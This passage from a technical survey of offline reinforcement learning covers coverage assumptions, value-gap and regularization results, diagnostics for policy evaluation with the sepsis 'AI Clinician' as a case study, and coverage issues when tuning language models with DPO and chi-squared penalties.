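Liu and colleagues separate the difficulty of estimating $Q^\star$ from the difficulty of choosing a policy given what remains uncertain. Let $F_{\mathrm{conf}}$ be the set of functions that the data have not ruled out, and let $M_{\mathrm{conf}}$ be the set of MDPs whose optimal value function is in $F_{\mathrm{conf}}$. For an MDP M with optimal policy $\pi_M$, add up the expected Bellman errors of a function f over an episode of $\pi_M$ in M, and call the square of this total D(f, M). The learner then picks a random mixture ρ of policies that minimizes

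$$\max_{M \in M_{\mathrm{conf}}}\Big\{ J_M(\pi_M) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\rho}[J_M(\pi)] - \eta \max_{f \in F_{\mathrm{conf}}} D(f,M)\Big\},$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the value of π in M and η is a positive weight. The smallest achievable value of this expression is the *decision complexity*. If the true MDP $M^\star$ is in $M_{\mathrm{conf}}$, the expression in braces for $M^\star$ is at most the decision complexity. Rearranging gives

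$$J(\pi^\star) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \le \text{decision complexity} + \eta \max_{f \in F_{\mathrm{conf}}} D(f,M^\star).$$

The last maximum is the *estimation error*. In the example, it is at most Δ², or 0.0001, even if the data rule out none of the four functions. The best mixture chooses u or v with equal probability and always ends with z, which loses 0.505 in every world. The decision complexity is therefore 0.505 − 0.0001η. The bound on the loss is 0.505 for every η, and almost none of the loss comes from errors in estimating $Q^\star$.

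The framework adapts an earlier one for online learning, which measures D under the learner's own policy. An online learner can run that policy to collect evidence against a false model, but an offline learner's policy produces no data until deployment. Liu and colleagues therefore measure D under the optimal policy of each candidate MDP. If the data barely cover that policy, functions in $F_{\mathrm{conf}}$ can have large Bellman errors under it, and subtracting ηD gives that candidate less influence on the decision. The data do cover the true MDP's optimal policy, so D is typically of the order of C*/n for that MDP.

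The decision rule also differs from a common form of pessimism, which picks the function in $F_{\mathrm{conf}}$ with the lowest optimal value and acts greedily on it. Suppose treatments x and y are worth 1 and 0 in one possible world, and 0.49 and 0.51 in another. The lowest optimal value is 0.51, so this method chooses y and loses 1 if the first world is real. Choosing the treatment with the best worst case gives x, which loses at most 0.02. Maximizing the worst case is harder in multi-step problems when the learner has only candidates for $Q^\star$, because they don't give the values of other policies. Liu and colleagues avoid this by searching over the MDPs themselves, which is useful for proving guarantees but would be hard in practice.

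### A clear best action in every state

The decision is much easier if the best action in each state is better than every other action by at least some known amount g, called the *value gap*. Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, assume this gap and *density-ratio realizability*, but not Bellman completeness. Density-ratio realizability means that a second function class W contains the ratio $w^\star = d^\star/d^D$ between the optimal policy's occupancy and the data distribution.

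If we knew $w^\star$, we could weight each tuple by it and estimate a function's average Bellman error under the optimal policy. Noise from random next states averages out, so this estimate doesn't need the correction that squared errors do. Since we don't know which member of W is $w^\star$, the learner keeps only functions whose weighted average error is small for every member. It also discards functions with a gap below g. From the rest, it chooses the $\hat f$ with the lowest starting value and acts greedily on it.

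To see how the gap helps, follow the optimal policy and apply the telescoping argument to $\hat f$. Whenever the greedy policy of $\hat f$ would have chosen a different action, $\hat f$ values the optimal action at least g below its own choice. The starting value of $\hat f$ is therefore at least the optimal return, plus g times the expected number of disagreements, minus the total Bellman error. But $\hat f$ has the lowest starting value of all the remaining functions, including $Q^\star$, so its starting value can't exceed the optimal return. If $\epsilon_0$ bounds the average Bellman error at each step, this gives

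$$g \times \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[\text{number of disagreements}] \le H\epsilon_0.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a disagreement can cost at most the H units available in an episode, so the loss is at most $H^2\epsilon_0/g$. The full guarantee requires

$$\frac{8C^2H^7\ln(2|F||W|H/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 g^2}$$

tuples in total, where C bounds all the ratios in W at each step.

Without the gap, the same approach can still estimate the *value* of the optimal policy, with $H^5$ in place of $H^7$ and no $g^2$. Estimating the optimal value takes 3.5 billion tuples, compared with 140 trillion for finding the policy, when H = 20, C = 2, g = 0.1, each class has a million functions, and the target is an error of 5% of the maximum return with 95% confidence.

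Chen and Jiang show with a small example that their algorithm can fail because of ties, even with unlimited data. Going left at the start leads to a reward of 1 and going right leads to nothing, but the data contain only the left branch. An incorrect value function that assigns 1 to both directions passes every check, and if the algorithm breaks the tie by going right, it earns 0. This counterexample does not show that other algorithms would fail.

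Their method needs either knowledge of g or a small amount of online interaction to test policies based on different guesses of g. Liu and colleagues remove this requirement and also show that Bellman completeness can replace density-ratio realizability when there is a gap. The required sample size still grows as the gap shrinks, and the 1/Δ² in their lower bound shows that this is unavoidable when the number of states is large.

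The requirement of a minimum gap over all states fails for almost any continuous choice, such as a dose, because the second-best dose can be arbitrarily close in value to the best. Chen and Jiang's bound still holds with ties in some states, as long as some function in F with a large gap approximates $Q^\star$ well elsewhere and no member of W gives the tied states much weight. For linear value functions, Liu and colleagues replace the gap with a condition on how quickly value falls as an action's features move away from those of the best action. If value falls at least in proportion to the square of the distance, and estimation error shrinks as 1/n, their bound implies a sample size of order 1/ε⁴.

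A gap also helps only if the comparator is the optimal policy. Liu and colleagues modify their example so that u has an expected first reward of 0.6 and v has 0.5 in every world. The learner can quickly learn that u has the higher expected reward, but this no longer indicates which treatment leads to B. A policy that goes to B and gives z is well covered by the data, but the learner needs many more tuples to match it reliably. Version-space pessimism can compete with any covered policy, but it requires stronger assumptions.

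### Penalties and density ratios

Regularization makes the decision easier by changing the objective. If the objective penalizes departures from a reference policy, a small change in estimated values changes the optimal policy only slightly. Under suitable penalties, single-policy coverage and Bellman completeness are enough to learn a policy that is near-optimal for the penalized objective. Liu and colleagues use this to give the first sample-complexity guarantee for Conservative Q-Learning beyond the tabular setting.

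However, regularization doesn't make their hard example easy. Suppose the penalty is the relative entropy from the doctors' policy, which always gives z at the end. Giving x or y would then carry an infinite penalty, so the best penalized value is 0 in A and 1 in B. F must contain this new value function, which depends on the hidden groups, so F again needs a function for every possible division of the states.

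*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), by Zhan and colleagues, combines regularization with density-ratio realizability. It requires only that the function classes contain the value function and the density ratio of the regularized problem, so it needs neither completeness nor a value gap. To get within a smaller error ε of the best unregularized return, the learner has to weaken the regularization, and the required sample size grows as about 1/ε⁶. Halving the error then takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of 1/ε².

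Density ratios can also be as hard to represent as value functions. In the hard example, $w^\star$ is 2 on $W_B$ and 0 on $W_A$, so W must also contain a function for every possible division. A hospital that knows its doctors' habits may still know very little about how often an optimal policy would encounter each kind of patient.

Liu and colleagues control the estimation error in another way, using how the data were collected. Suppose the average Bellman error of any function under any policy is an inner product of two low-dimensional vectors, one depending on the policy and the other on the function. The dimension of these vectors is called the *Bellman rank*. The data collector repeatedly picks a policy at random and records two independent tuples from it. For each function, multiplying the errors from the two tuples gives an unbiased estimate of the squared average error under that policy.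 A hospital, for example, could label records by doctor and pair tuples from two of the same doctor's patients. The data must also cover the optimal policy's vector. Liu and colleagues prove that dropping either the pairing or this form of coverage makes learning with polynomially many samples impossible in general.

### Which assumptions are enough

In the table below, "sufficient" means that some algorithm can find a near-optimal policy, or one nearly as good as a covered comparator, from a polynomial number of samples. This number can depend on the horizon, the coverage coefficient, the logarithm of the class size or the number of features, the target accuracy and any value gap, but not directly on the number of states. "Insufficient" means that every algorithm needs more samples than this on some problem that meets the assumptions.

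The open case assumes single-policy coverage, data consisting of whole trajectories, and linear value functions for every policy. In 2025, Che knew of no result on this case and suspected that these assumptions are sufficient. The lower bound by Liu and colleagues doesn't settle it, because their function class doesn't contain the value functions of many policies.

| Coverage | Function class and other conditions | Verdict | Source |
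|---|---|---|---|
| Feature coverage | Linear value functions for every policy | Insufficient | Wang, Foster and Kakade |
| All-policy | F contains every policy's value function; separate tuples | Insufficient | Foster and colleagues |
| All-policy | Linear value functions for every policy; whole trajectories | Sufficient | Tkachuk and colleagues |
| All-policy | F contains $Q^\star$ and is Bellman complete | Sufficient | Chen and Jiang (2019) |
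| Pushforward | F contains $Q^\star$ | Sufficient | Xie and Jiang |
| Single-policy | F contains every candidate policy's value function and is complete for each policy's update | Sufficient | Xie and colleagues |
| Single-policy | Linear class, Bellman complete | Sufficient | Golowich and Moitra |
| Single-policy | General class, contains $Q^\star$ and is Bellman complete | Insufficient | Liu and colleagues |
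| Single-policy | As in the previous row, with a value gap | Sufficient | Liu and colleagues |
| Single-policy | F contains $Q^\star$, W contains $w^\star$, known value gap | Sufficient | Chen and Jiang (2022) |
| Single-policy | Classes contain the value function and density ratio of the regularized problem | Sufficient, at about 1/ε⁶ | *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* |
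| Single-policy | Linear value functions for every policy; whole trajectories | Open as of 2025 | Che |

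## Estimating coverage and policy value before deployment

Every "sufficient" entry in this table assumes that the data cover certain policies. Before a hospital acts on a learned policy, it needs to know whether its records meet that assumption and how well the policy would perform, and it has to estimate both from those records alone.

### Why the coverage coefficient is usually unknown

The coefficient $C_\pi$ compares how often π visits each state-action pair with how often the data contain it. The hospital can estimate the frequency in the data by counting. The frequency under π depends on how patients would respond to π's treatments, which is part of what the hospital is trying to learn.

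If there are only a few states, a learner can check coverage one visit at a time. It knows the starting states, so it can count how often the doctors took π's first action there. If they took it often, the learner can see from the records which states come next and repeat the check at the second visit. It has to stop at the first gap in the records. In the clinic where doctors always gave the standard drug at the first visit, a policy that starts with the strong drug fails the first check. The learner then knows that $C_\pi$ is infinite, but it can't tell which other records it would need because it hasn't seen which states follow the strong drug.

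If there are too many states for any to recur, counting fails. The learner can fit a model of the transitions and simulate π in it, but the model is least reliable where the data are thin. If no recorded patient had a certain complication, the model will probably predict that π never causes it, and π will seem to stay among states that the data cover. The finer measures $C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}}$ and $C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}}$ have the same problem, because they also depend on which states π visits.

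### Choosing between two value functions

A practitioner could instead try several ways of estimating π's value and keep the best one. In supervised learning, this means comparing errors on held-out data. Jiang and Xie use a minimal problem to show how hard the equivalent step is in offline reinforcement learning. The task is to identify which of two given functions is exactly $Q^\pi$, using plenty of data that cover π well.

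Neither fitted Q-iteration nor Bellman residual minimization can choose between two candidate value functions using those functions alone, because both need a function class that contains the candidates' Bellman updates. Choosing the candidate with the smaller squared error in the Bellman equation can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data, as in the earlier example of doctors who always gave the standard drug.

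A team that wants to rank several trained policies could evaluate each with fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy, but that method has its own settings, such as the network size and the number of rounds. Different settings may rank the policies differently, and there is no held-out score for choosing among the settings. Adding a second evaluator to check the first doesn't solve this, because the second has the same problem.

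The tournament of Xie and Jiang, described earlier for $Q^\star$, also works for $Q^\pi$, but it needs good coverage in every merged problem that its pairwise comparisons create, which is also hard to check. Jiang and Xie also mention a simpler method from 2025 that builds on least-squares temporal difference learning. With the two candidates as features, its equations require the Bellman error, multiplied by each feature, to average zero over the data. The error is not squared, so the noise from random next states averages out.

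In the clinic example, the true function (0.68 for moderate patients, 1.0 for improved and 0.2 for worse) passes this test. The wrong function (0.70, 0.90 and 0.40) has Bellman errors of −0.1 for improved patients and 0.2 for worse ones. These errors average −0.022 when multiplied by the first candidate and −0.011 when multiplied by the second. A few hundred tuples are enough to distinguish the first average from zero.

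For features φ, the method works if the matrix

$$A = \Sigma_D - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s',\pi)^\top\big]$$

is invertible and its smallest singular value is not too close to zero. Here φ(s′,π) is the feature vector of the next state with π's action, so the hospital can estimate A from its records. In the two-state example that defeated feature coverage, A is zero, which correctly signals the problem. However, the smallest singular value changes with the units of the features, and it is zero if one feature merely duplicates another. Jiang and Xie say that very little is known about what it measures when the data come from a different policy.

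### Effective sample size

The most common diagnostic in medical applications comes from importance sampling. If trajectory i has weight $w_i$, Kish's *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of trajectories if all the weights are the same, and falls toward 1 as a single trajectory dominates. Suppose 99 patients have weight 1 and one patient, whose treatments the new policy strongly favours and the doctors rarely chose, has weight 100. The weights add up to 199 and their squares to 10,099, so the effective sample size is 199²/10,099 ≈ 3.9. The estimate is about as reliable as an average over four patients, because one patient has half of the total weight.

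*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates offline reinforcement learning for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. For a policy trained with Conservative Q-Learning, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was about $10^{15}$.

The effective sample size can also miss serious gaps in coverage. Suppose doctors give drug B to one patient in a thousand, and the new policy would give it to half of them. There is about a 90% chance that 100 records contain no use of B. Every record then has a weight of about 0.5, and the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, even though the data contain no examples of the drug the new policy would give to half the patients. The effective sample size misses this gap because multiplying all the weights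 by the same number leaves it unchanged. The average weight would reveal the gap, since it should be close to 1 but is only about 0.5.

A low effective sample size can also be misleading. It is a sign that importance sampling may fail, but other methods may still work. In the one-state loop, simple averages evaluated the policy accurately even though importance sampling failed.

Doubly robust estimators are one attempt to reduce the variance, using importance weights to correct the errors of a fitted value function. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out, their accuracy still depends on the effective sample size. In the stroke study, a doubly robust estimate with weights capped at 10 differed from the fitted Q-iteration estimate by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02 for agreement. With a reward adjusted for confounding, the difference was 0.007. But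 two such estimates may agree just because the correction is based on little data, so agreement alone is weak evidence that either is right.

### Density ratios and leverage scores

Other diagnostics look at state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. One approach estimates the ratio $w = d^\pi/d^D$ directly, without first modelling the transitions. By the telescoping argument, the true ratio satisfies

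$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[w(s,a)\,\big(f(s,a) - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big] = (1-\gamma)\,f(s_0,\pi)$$

for every function f, where $s_0$ is the starting state and the ratio is finite. A learner searches a class of weight functions for one that satisfies this equation for many test functions f. Large weights then show where π would go much more often than the data do, without the exponential growth of trajectory weights.

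If f is the single feature in the two-state example, the left side is zero for any weight on the recorded state, but the right side is not. No weight satisfies the equation, so the learner gets a warning. The learner may get no such warning in the dosing example, where the doctors gave only 20 mg and 40 mg and the new policy always gives 30 mg. If all the test functions are linear in the dose, a weight of 1 on every record satisfies the equation. The estimated ratio is then the same as if the data had come from the new policy, although no patient received 30 mg.

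*Leverage scores* measure how unusual a feature vector is compared with the data. In the dosing example, the score $\phi^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\phi$ is higher for 50 mg than for either recorded dose, so it correctly identifies 50 mg as an extrapolation. The ridge version adds a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, which keeps the score finite when a direction is missing from the data. The penalty for linear MDPs is proportional to the square root of this ridge score.

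However, leverage scores depend on the features, so an unseen state can look well covered. In the two-state example with γ = 0.95, the unseen state has a score of 1.11, while the recorded state has a score of 1. For neural networks, a common heuristic uses the last layer as the feature vector, but Jiang and Xie note that the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

Steier recommends checking coverage with density ratios and leverage scores before proposing a new policy. If coverage looks poor, the team should instead report an interval for a policy's value, and should not deploy anything until it has more data. He also suggests testing the function class by fitting value functions by regression and checking whether their Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. Growing errors show that the class is wrong, but passing the test does not prove the class right, since the hub example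 would also pass.

### The AI Clinician and sepsis

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, is the main cause of death in hospitals. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy for choosing these doses. The work drew on the records of 96,000 US patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

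The team's main evidence was that the policy's treatments had a reliably higher estimated value, on average, than the doctors' treatments, and that in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's recommendations.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had tested both kinds of evidence a few months earlier on their own policy. Three of them had also worked on the AI Clinician. The data covered 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, and the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The only reward was +100 for survival or −100 for death, given at the end. The researchers repeatedly trained on 80% of the patients and evaluated on the other 3,855.

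The learned policy was deterministic, so only patients whose doctors had followed it at every step received a positive weight.

| Policy | Matching test patients | Their average stay |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 decisions (15 hours) |
| Doctors' most common action in each state | 167 | 6 decisions (24 hours) |
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 decisions (52 hours) |

Kish's effective sample size is smaller than these counts, because the matching patients don't all have the same weight. Even if they did, the 95% margin of error for a mortality rate near the group's 21% would be about 16 percentage points. The matching patients are also unrepresentative, because shorter stays are more likely to match. If doctors follow the policy half the time, about one in 16 four-decision stays will match, but only one in 8,192 thirteen-decision stays.

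The four-hour time step is a modelling choice, which *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines. Shorter steps mean more decisions per stay, so a complete match is less likely.

The value estimates depended heavily on the method. On the researchers' scale, the doctors' policy is worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50 for stays of average length.

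| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Unweighted importance sampling | Estimates for the learned policy far outside the possible range of −100 to 100 |
| Simulation in a fitted model | As high as 70 for the learned policy |
| Weighted doubly robust | Learned policy appears better than the doctors |
| Weighted importance sampling, computed per decision | That advantage disappears, and never treating anyone looks best |

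Gottesman and colleagues attribute the last result to selection. The patients whose treatment matches a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors are those the doctors left untreated, mostly because they were less ill. The doubly robust method avoids this result, but it uses the fitted model, so its estimates retain some of that model's upward bias.

The second piece of evidence, matching doses, was no better. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations, but the same pattern appeared for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that usually recommends small doses will look good by this measure. Most of the recommended doses were small because the researchers had grouped doses by quartile, and only the top quartile contained large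 ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether the AI Clinician's recommendations were good.

The learned policies also changed with details of the set-up. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. When they repeated the clustering from a different random start, most recommendations changed, and agreement averaged only 26%. Their policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the data received aggressive treatment and many died, so the algorithm overestimated the value of minimal treatment, for which it had almost no records. Pessimism addresses this problem.

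Checking individual recommendations can reveal errors of this kind that an average value hides. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) studied the treatments that the AI Clinician suggested for particular patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

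All these estimates also rest on assumptions about how the doctors made their decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists two conditions for interpreting them causally. Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the one that the recorded treatment would produce. Sequential exchangeability means that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Every diagnostic above could give a good result even if the second condition fails, because each takes the recorded state as complete. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the recorded state is complete, so people who know the disease have to judge whether it is.

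They recommend evaluating only policies that stay close to what doctors already do, and allowing several treatments per state. A policy that gives some probability to each of a few reasonable treatments matches many more records and leaves the final choice to the doctor. But an estimate of J(π) assumes that doctors follow π exactly, while patients experience a mixture of the algorithm's advice and the doctor's judgement. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which studied how clinicians respond to such advice using a model based on the AI Clinician, points out that recommendations have an effect only if someone acts on them. Advice may also affect decisions less directly, which is the subject of *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026).

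### Error amplification with trained networks

Checking the sepsis estimates against the truth would require treating patients, but in a simulator researchers can run the policy and measure the error. Wang and colleagues did this in 2021 to test whether the error amplification in the worst-case theory also occurs with neural network features.

One experiment tested estimates of a trained policy's value from offline data on six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk. For each task, a policy was trained online, and the last hidden layer of its value network was used as the features. A linear function of these features can represent the trained policy's value well, so realizability holds approximately. The offline dataset contained a million samples from the trained policy, plus samples from other policies.

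With least-squares temporal difference learning and added data from random actions, the root mean squared errors on two robot tasks were as follows.

| Added random data | Hopper (average value 321) | Walker2d (average value 337) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million samples | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million samples | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million samples | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The error on Walker2d rose from 4% to 20% of the average value, even though the dataset still contained the million useful samples. The results varied considerably across the five repetitions, but both tasks showed the same trend. Fitted Q-iteration also generally got worse as the researchers added random data, and so did a version with random features instead of learned ones.

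A second experiment added a million samples from one of four weaker policies and tested whether fitted Q-iteration was accurate enough to tell the trained policy from the weaker one. Over six tasks and four policies per task, the error was smaller than the true difference in value in only 5 of 24 cases, 4 of them on the same task. In 9 cases the error exceeded 1,000. The error didn't rise steadily as the added policy got worse. On Walker2d, it was above 1,000 with data from the second-best of the four policies and 43 with data from the third-best.

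These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the method's only setting, the strength of regularization, to minimize the true error. A practitioner couldn't do this without access to the environment, and on Walker2d the choice made a large difference once the dataset included random data. Ni and colleagues also tuned their 2026 benchmark results in the true environment.

Wang and colleagues trace the growth of the error to one matrix. Let $\hat\Lambda$ be the feature covariance matrix of the data, with a small regularization term, and let

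$$L = \hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s'_i,\pi)^\top.$$

Each round of fitted Q-iteration multiplies the existing parameter error by γL and adds new error from noise and regularization. If γL stretches some direction by a factor above 1 in every round, the error in that direction grows exponentially. In the two-state example, γL is 1, so the initial error never shrinks.

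A practitioner can compute L from the records, the features and the policy, without knowing any true values. L can therefore be used to check directly for error amplification, though only for this algorithm with these features. In a simulation with 100 random features and γ = 0.99, the error and the powers of L grew at almost the same exponential rate. The growth was much slower with 200 data points than with 100, even though both datasets covered the feature space.

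As in problems with a fixed number of steps, either Bellman completeness or very close agreement between the data and the policy prevents this growth. For discounted problems, the guarantee from close agreement requires the feature covariance of the recorded next states under π's actions to be less than 1/γ² times that of the data in every direction. For γ = 0.99, it can exceed the data's covariance by only about 2%.

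The failures only partly resemble the theory's hard examples. The trained policy's own samples make up at least a third of every dataset, so its concentrability coefficient is at most 3, ignoring discounting. Missing states explained the failure in the hub example, but they cannot explain these. The features seem instead to lack Bellman completeness. The harm done by added data also resembles the over-coverage in the example by Foster and his co-authors, where records of irrelevant states hid the answer.

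But every algorithm fails on that example, whereas the experiments tested only two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling with the correct weights would work well on their datasets, because so many of the trajectories come from the policy under evaluation. The datasets therefore contained the necessary information, even though the two algorithms didn't use it. A hospital using importance sampling would have to rely on the patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, and the sepsis data included 25 such patients.

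## Coverage when language models are tuned on fixed preference data

Developers who tune a language model on fixed data often know the exact probabilities behind the recorded answers, because another model wrote them, whereas a hospital rarely knows the exact probabilities behind its doctors' choices. The developers still have to ask whether the recorded answers cover what the tuned model will write.

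### Prompts, answers and the reference model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an MDP for this process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action simply adds its token to the text, so the transitions are known. But different texts never lead to the same state, so the states form a tree, like the earlier environment that no practical dataset covers. The ratio between two models' probabilities for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, as in importance sampling. If tuning makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

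Theorists usually treat the whole answer as one action, which turns the problem into a contextual bandit with an enormous number of actions. Errors can't build up through bootstrapping, and Bellman completeness no longer matters. The logging policy is usually the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a pretrained model fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Coverage then depends on how likely good answers are under this model.

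### Two ways to use the same preferences

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer a person preferred. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer y has a hidden reward r(y), and that people prefer a to b with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that the higher-reward response is preferred. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so the labels carry information only about reward differences.

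The usual goal is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The second expectation is the KL divergence, or relative entropy, from the reference model. As with behaviour regularization, the best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

Online methods first fit a reward model to the labels. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model. All the information about human preferences still comes from the fixed dataset.

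Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a reward model nor newly generated answers. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, so every policy implies a reward function. DPO looks for the policy whose implied rewards best fit the preference labels. Some early work described DPO as equivalent to reinforcement learning with a learned reward model because both start from the same data and objective.

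### Why direct preference optimization needs wider coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two approaches need different coverage. Suppose the data come from the reference model, and let ε be the mean squared error of DPO's implied rewards on that model's answers. If the concentrability coefficient is at most C for every policy, DPO's loss is at most on the order of C√ε. But, as in the earlier tree, this condition requires the reference model to give every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{94}$ answers of 20 tokens, so C must be at least that large.

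They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without this condition. In their example there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives only the first two. If a policy's implied rewards for these two are both 0.01 too low and β = 0.1, its probabilities for them are $e^{-0.1}$ times the optimal ones, which leaves 9.5% for the third answer. The implied rewards are nearly correct on the data, but the KL penalty is infinite because the reference model never gives the third answer.

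A real language model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so the penalty would be finite. If the reference model gave the third answer once in a trillion times, it would add about 0.24 to the penalty, and the data would still almost certainly contain no example of it.

An online method computes the penalty on the tuned model's own answers, so it can detect this drift. Suppose the reward model's predictions lie between −R and R. The tuned policy must do at least as well on the predicted objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so the tuned policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. The data only need to cover policies within this bound. Song and colleagues prove that the online method's loss is of the order of C√ε, where C is now the largest coefficient among these policies.

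This argument requires a bounded reward model. The paper acknowledges that the same three-answer example would defeat an online method if the reward model could predict an unlimited reward for the third answer. DPO would also need only the weaker coverage condition if it could discard every policy too far from the reference model.

They tested a practical version of that idea, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on newly generated answers that need no preference labels. They tuned two models to summarize forum posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

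| Parameters | Method | Win rate | KL from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These results support the explanation that DPO drifts because it applies the penalty only to recorded answers. They don't directly compare DPO with a fully online method, though Song and colleagues note that HyPO's win rate is still below earlier results for such a method.

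### Why the KL penalty is weak

Limiting the KL divergence does not keep the density ratio small. Suppose a tuned model gives one answer 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. That answer can be about 57,000 times as likely as under the reference model if the KL divergence is 1, and more than a billion times as likely if it is 2.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which is proportional, up to a constant, to the average of π/π_ref under the tuned policy. The next table shows how much an answer that the tuned model gives 10% of the time adds to each average, before multiplying by β.

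| Density ratio of the answer | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 10,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.61 | 1,000,000 |

The size of the χ² penalty also matches the uncertainty in the rewards. The average of π/π_ref under π equals the average squared density ratio over the data, the coverage measure that Farahmand and his co-authors used for value functions. Call it $C_\pi$. If ε is now the root mean square error of estimated reward differences on the reference model's answers, the average error under π is at most of the order of $\epsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$. Ignoring constants, the learned policy can therefore benefit from overestimation by at most

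$$\epsilon\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}} - \beta C_{\hat\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

however poorly the data cover it. Only the comparator's coverage remains in the bound, as with other forms of pessimism.

Their algorithm, χPO, is a small change to DPO. It replaces ln(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref), keeping the logarithm so that every policy still implies a reward function. With a suitable β, its loss against a comparator with coefficient C* is at most of the order of

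$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^\star\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of labelled pairs, rewards lie between 0 and R, V bounds the implied reward differences, and Π is the class of policies, which must contain the best policy for the penalized objective. The factor $e^{2R}$ is 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. It is large because people almost always prefer a much better answer, so the labels say little about how much better it is. The best β also depends on C*, which the developer doesn't know. A default β gives a bound with C* in place of $\sqrt{C^\star}$.

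### The two penalties on a misleading dataset

An example by Huang and colleagues shows the difference. The reference model gives a safe answer worth ½ half of the time, each of two rare answers once in 2,000 times, and a worthless answer the rest of the time. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. There is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in 1,000 labelled pairs, and the learner may then guess wrong.

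With β = 0.05, the DPO policy would give the bad rare answer 96% of the time, while χPO would give it 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99% of the time. Compared with always giving the safe answer, DPO loses 0.48 and χPO loses 0.003. Raising β to 0.15 would cut DPO's loss to 0.03, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder example in which no β gives DPO a comparable guarantee.

They also tested both methods on summaries, using a model with a billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge.

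| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row uses a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the noise. The χ² penalty helps most when training is long or regularization is weak. Even χPO did worse after four passes than after one at β = 0.05.

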